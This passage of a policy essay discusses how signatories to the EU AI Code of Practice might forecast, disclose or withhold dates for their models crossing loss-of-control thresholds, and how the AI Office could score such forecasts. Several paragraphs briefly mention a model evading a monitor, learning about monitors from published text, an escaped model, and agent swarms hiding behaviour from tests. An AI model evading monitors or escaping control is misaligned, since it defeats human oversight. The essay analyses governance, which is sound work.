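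A reader who found a date from Anthropic would have to check which version of the policy it referred to. Readers had found parts of version 3 unclear, so Anthropic clarified its definition of the AI research threshold in version 3.1, also in April. About fourteen weeks later, the policy was at version 3.4. Anthropic said the clarifications in version 3.1 didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but even a small change in wording could change when a model close to a threshold counts as crossing it.

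Anthropic has said that the frameworks required by the EU Code build on its own policy. Its public policy may therefore resemble what the company gives the AI Office, although the confidential version could contain dates that the public one lacks.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI have also signed the Code. A newsletter on European digital rules, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 signatories in February and gave 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement. Only the signatories that provide models with systemic risk have to make forecasts. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

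| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | Public loss-of-control threshold | Public date for crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | Two stages of tests | None (April 2026 framework) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Stealth and situational awareness | None (September 2025 framework) |
| xAI | Yes | No tier defined | None possible without a tier |
| Anthropic | Yes | Tiers for sabotage and loss of control | Not established |
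| Microsoft | Yes | Separate threshold for loss of control | Not established |
| OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral AI | Yes | Not established | Not established |

### How a forecast can exist unseen

A signatory could have given the AI Office a full set of forecast percentiles without publishing any of them, because the Office receives the unredacted framework and the public receives at most a summary. The Office may have only about a week to read the forecast before the model goes on the market, if the signatory approves its framework as late as permitted and takes the full five business days to hand it over.

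Under Measure 10.2, a signatory need not publish even the summary if all its models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already judged safe. The Code requires the public summary of a model report to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. It doesn't specify what the summary of a framework must include, so a company could leave out the forecast and still appear to comply.

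Otherwise it must publish what is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and whether that includes the date is debatable. According to one of the recitals, signatories should interpret the whole chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. That aim favours publishing the date for cyberattacks, because hospitals and software companies can prepare only if they know roughly when the threat will arrive. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because the developer has to build most of the safeguards itself. But governments and the companies that rent out computing power might have to help find and shut down an escaped model, and they would also need time to prepare.

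A company may also remove details from the summary to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep its safeguards effective. Some removals would be reasonable. The illustrative developer's justification describes the monitor that a model has to evade, and a future model might learn about the monitor by training on the published text. An attacker could also benefit from knowing in which months a safeguard will be missing. These risks justify removing the description of the monitor and the schedule for the safeguards, but not the three percentiles.

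The changelog may also stay private, because the company can publish a summary of an update instead of the full version. A reader comparing two public summaries might therefore miss that the company had moved its median forecast forward by a year.

### What the AI Office could learn from confidential forecasts

The AI Office could build a track record of how accurate providers' forecasts are, which nobody outside it can do. If 5 to 15 providers each submitted one forecast for each of the Code's four specified risks, the Office would receive 20 to 60 forecasts per round. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their model tests and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, so the evidence for scoring an old forecast should still exist.

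Suppose the Office collected 40 forecasts with an average chance of 30% that the threshold would be crossed within a year, and models then crossed 20 of the 40 thresholds. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the crossings independent, the chance of 20 or more crossings would be less than 1%. In practice, the evidence of miscalibration would be weaker, because industry-wide progress could push many models past their thresholds at once. The Office would still have good reason to ask companies why their dates were too late.

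The Office could also publish the overall result without naming any company. Under one of the Code's recitals, the AI Act's confidentiality article covers information sent to the Office, so the Office can't simply post individual forecasts online. But a statement that companies had expected 12 crossings and seen 20, for example, would reveal little about any one of them. The public would also learn more from it about how reliable these forecasts are than from any single company's date.

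The Office may not have the staff for this work. The chairs and vice-chairs warned in July 2025 that it seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier, and that nobody there was assigned to do so. They recommended a foresight unit of people with strong technical records, and supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff. Until the Office has such a team, it may mainly check that a forecast has been included, even if the forecast is excellent. It should at least be able to check whether a company's percentiles contradict each other, which takes only a few minutes.

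The signatories also have not published a combined forecast. Their taskforce considered an overall industry view at its third meeting, but CADE's summary of the next meeting, on 17 July, mentions no result (*Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

One topic at that meeting, the "marginal-risk" clauses in some frameworks, does affect forecasts. These clauses let a company consider advancing its models' capabilities in response to a competitor deploying a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE, the AI Office insisted that companies use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

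Such a clause can bring the forecast date forward. Suppose the illustrative developer's forecast assumed a six-month training pause if its safeguards were late. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival's release would lead it to use the clause, the pause has only a 60% chance of happening. The developer should state that probability in its assumptions so that readers don't treat the pause as certain.

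### Company goals and personal warnings

Companies and their leaders publicly give dates for milestones other than the capabilities needed for loss of control. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal concerns research ability, and a less capable model might be able to get a flaw past a monitor years earlier.

OpenAI's goal also has no stated probability. Its target date, March 2028, is about 16 months after November 2026. If OpenAI's uncertainty had the same proportional spread as the illustrative developer's, its median would be about 10 months after November 2026 if it thought it had a 70% chance of meeting the goal, and about 25 months after if it thought it had a 30% chance. Companies often set ambitious goals to motivate staff and attract investors, so outsiders should probably not treat the target date as a median.

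The company can also influence whether it meets a goal. It can spend more on research if progress is slow, or relax its definition of an automated researcher. Meeting the goal would then reflect the company's determination as much as its ability to forecast. A forecast of when a threshold will be reached should allow for the chance that the company changes its plans, and should use a definition that the company can't change afterwards.

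Personal warnings are even harder to turn into a forecast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about swarms of AI agents within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027. The illustrative developer tests one model at a time, so its test could miss something that many agents working together might be able to hide but a single agent could not. But the warning gives no date for when a model would cross that test's threshold.

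Amodei also gives no probabilities for the period of six to twelve months. If its ends were the 10th and 90th percentiles, the range would be only six months wide, compared with 48 months for the illustrative developer, and would imply far more certainty than most people have about AI progress. The warning is more naturally read as describing a period in which Amodei thinks the danger is serious enough to act on, and he might think that even at a probability of 20%.

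Anthropic's earlier statement that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027 will also not be clearly wrong if no such system exists by then, because "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

These statements are still useful for checking a company's confidential forecast. If a chief executive publicly warned of a danger within a year while the company told the AI Office that its median estimate was four years away, the Office should ask why. The difference might be justified, since the two dates could refer to different events or to different companies' models. However, a personal warning does not commit the company, and the speaker can change their mind without having to issue a correction.

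### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a median overall score of 18% and gave Google DeepMind 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. A low overall score suggests that a framework lacks much of what good risk management requires. But it doesn't indicate whether a company has a forecast, because it combines many practices, and a company could score well on governance and testing without ever estimating when its models will cross a threshold.

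The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, covered documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in November 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares frameworks with the Code's requirements, starting with how companies set their risk tolerance. This suits forecasting better than a single score because readers can look up one requirement at a time.

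Such comparisons go out of date quickly. By July 2026, at least four of the five companies had replaced the versions the institute compared. Old versions can also be hard to trace. The Future of Life Institute lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, dated July 2025, but Meta's changelog goes straight from the first version in February 2025 to version 2 in April 2026. If a company published a forecast in a version that later disappeared from its changelog, a scorer might not know the forecast existed.

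An outside scorer could add a separate item for forecasting. It might give one point each for a defined event, a probability attached to a date, a justification that another team could check, and a record of earlier forecasts. Meta would get one point, for at least partly defining an event. The illustrative developer would get three points at once, and the fourth after its first revision if it kept the old forecast public. Because the scorer could grade only what is public, a company with an excellent confidential forecast would score the same as one with no forecast. The company with the confidential forecast could improve its score by publishing the percentiles and the reasoning.
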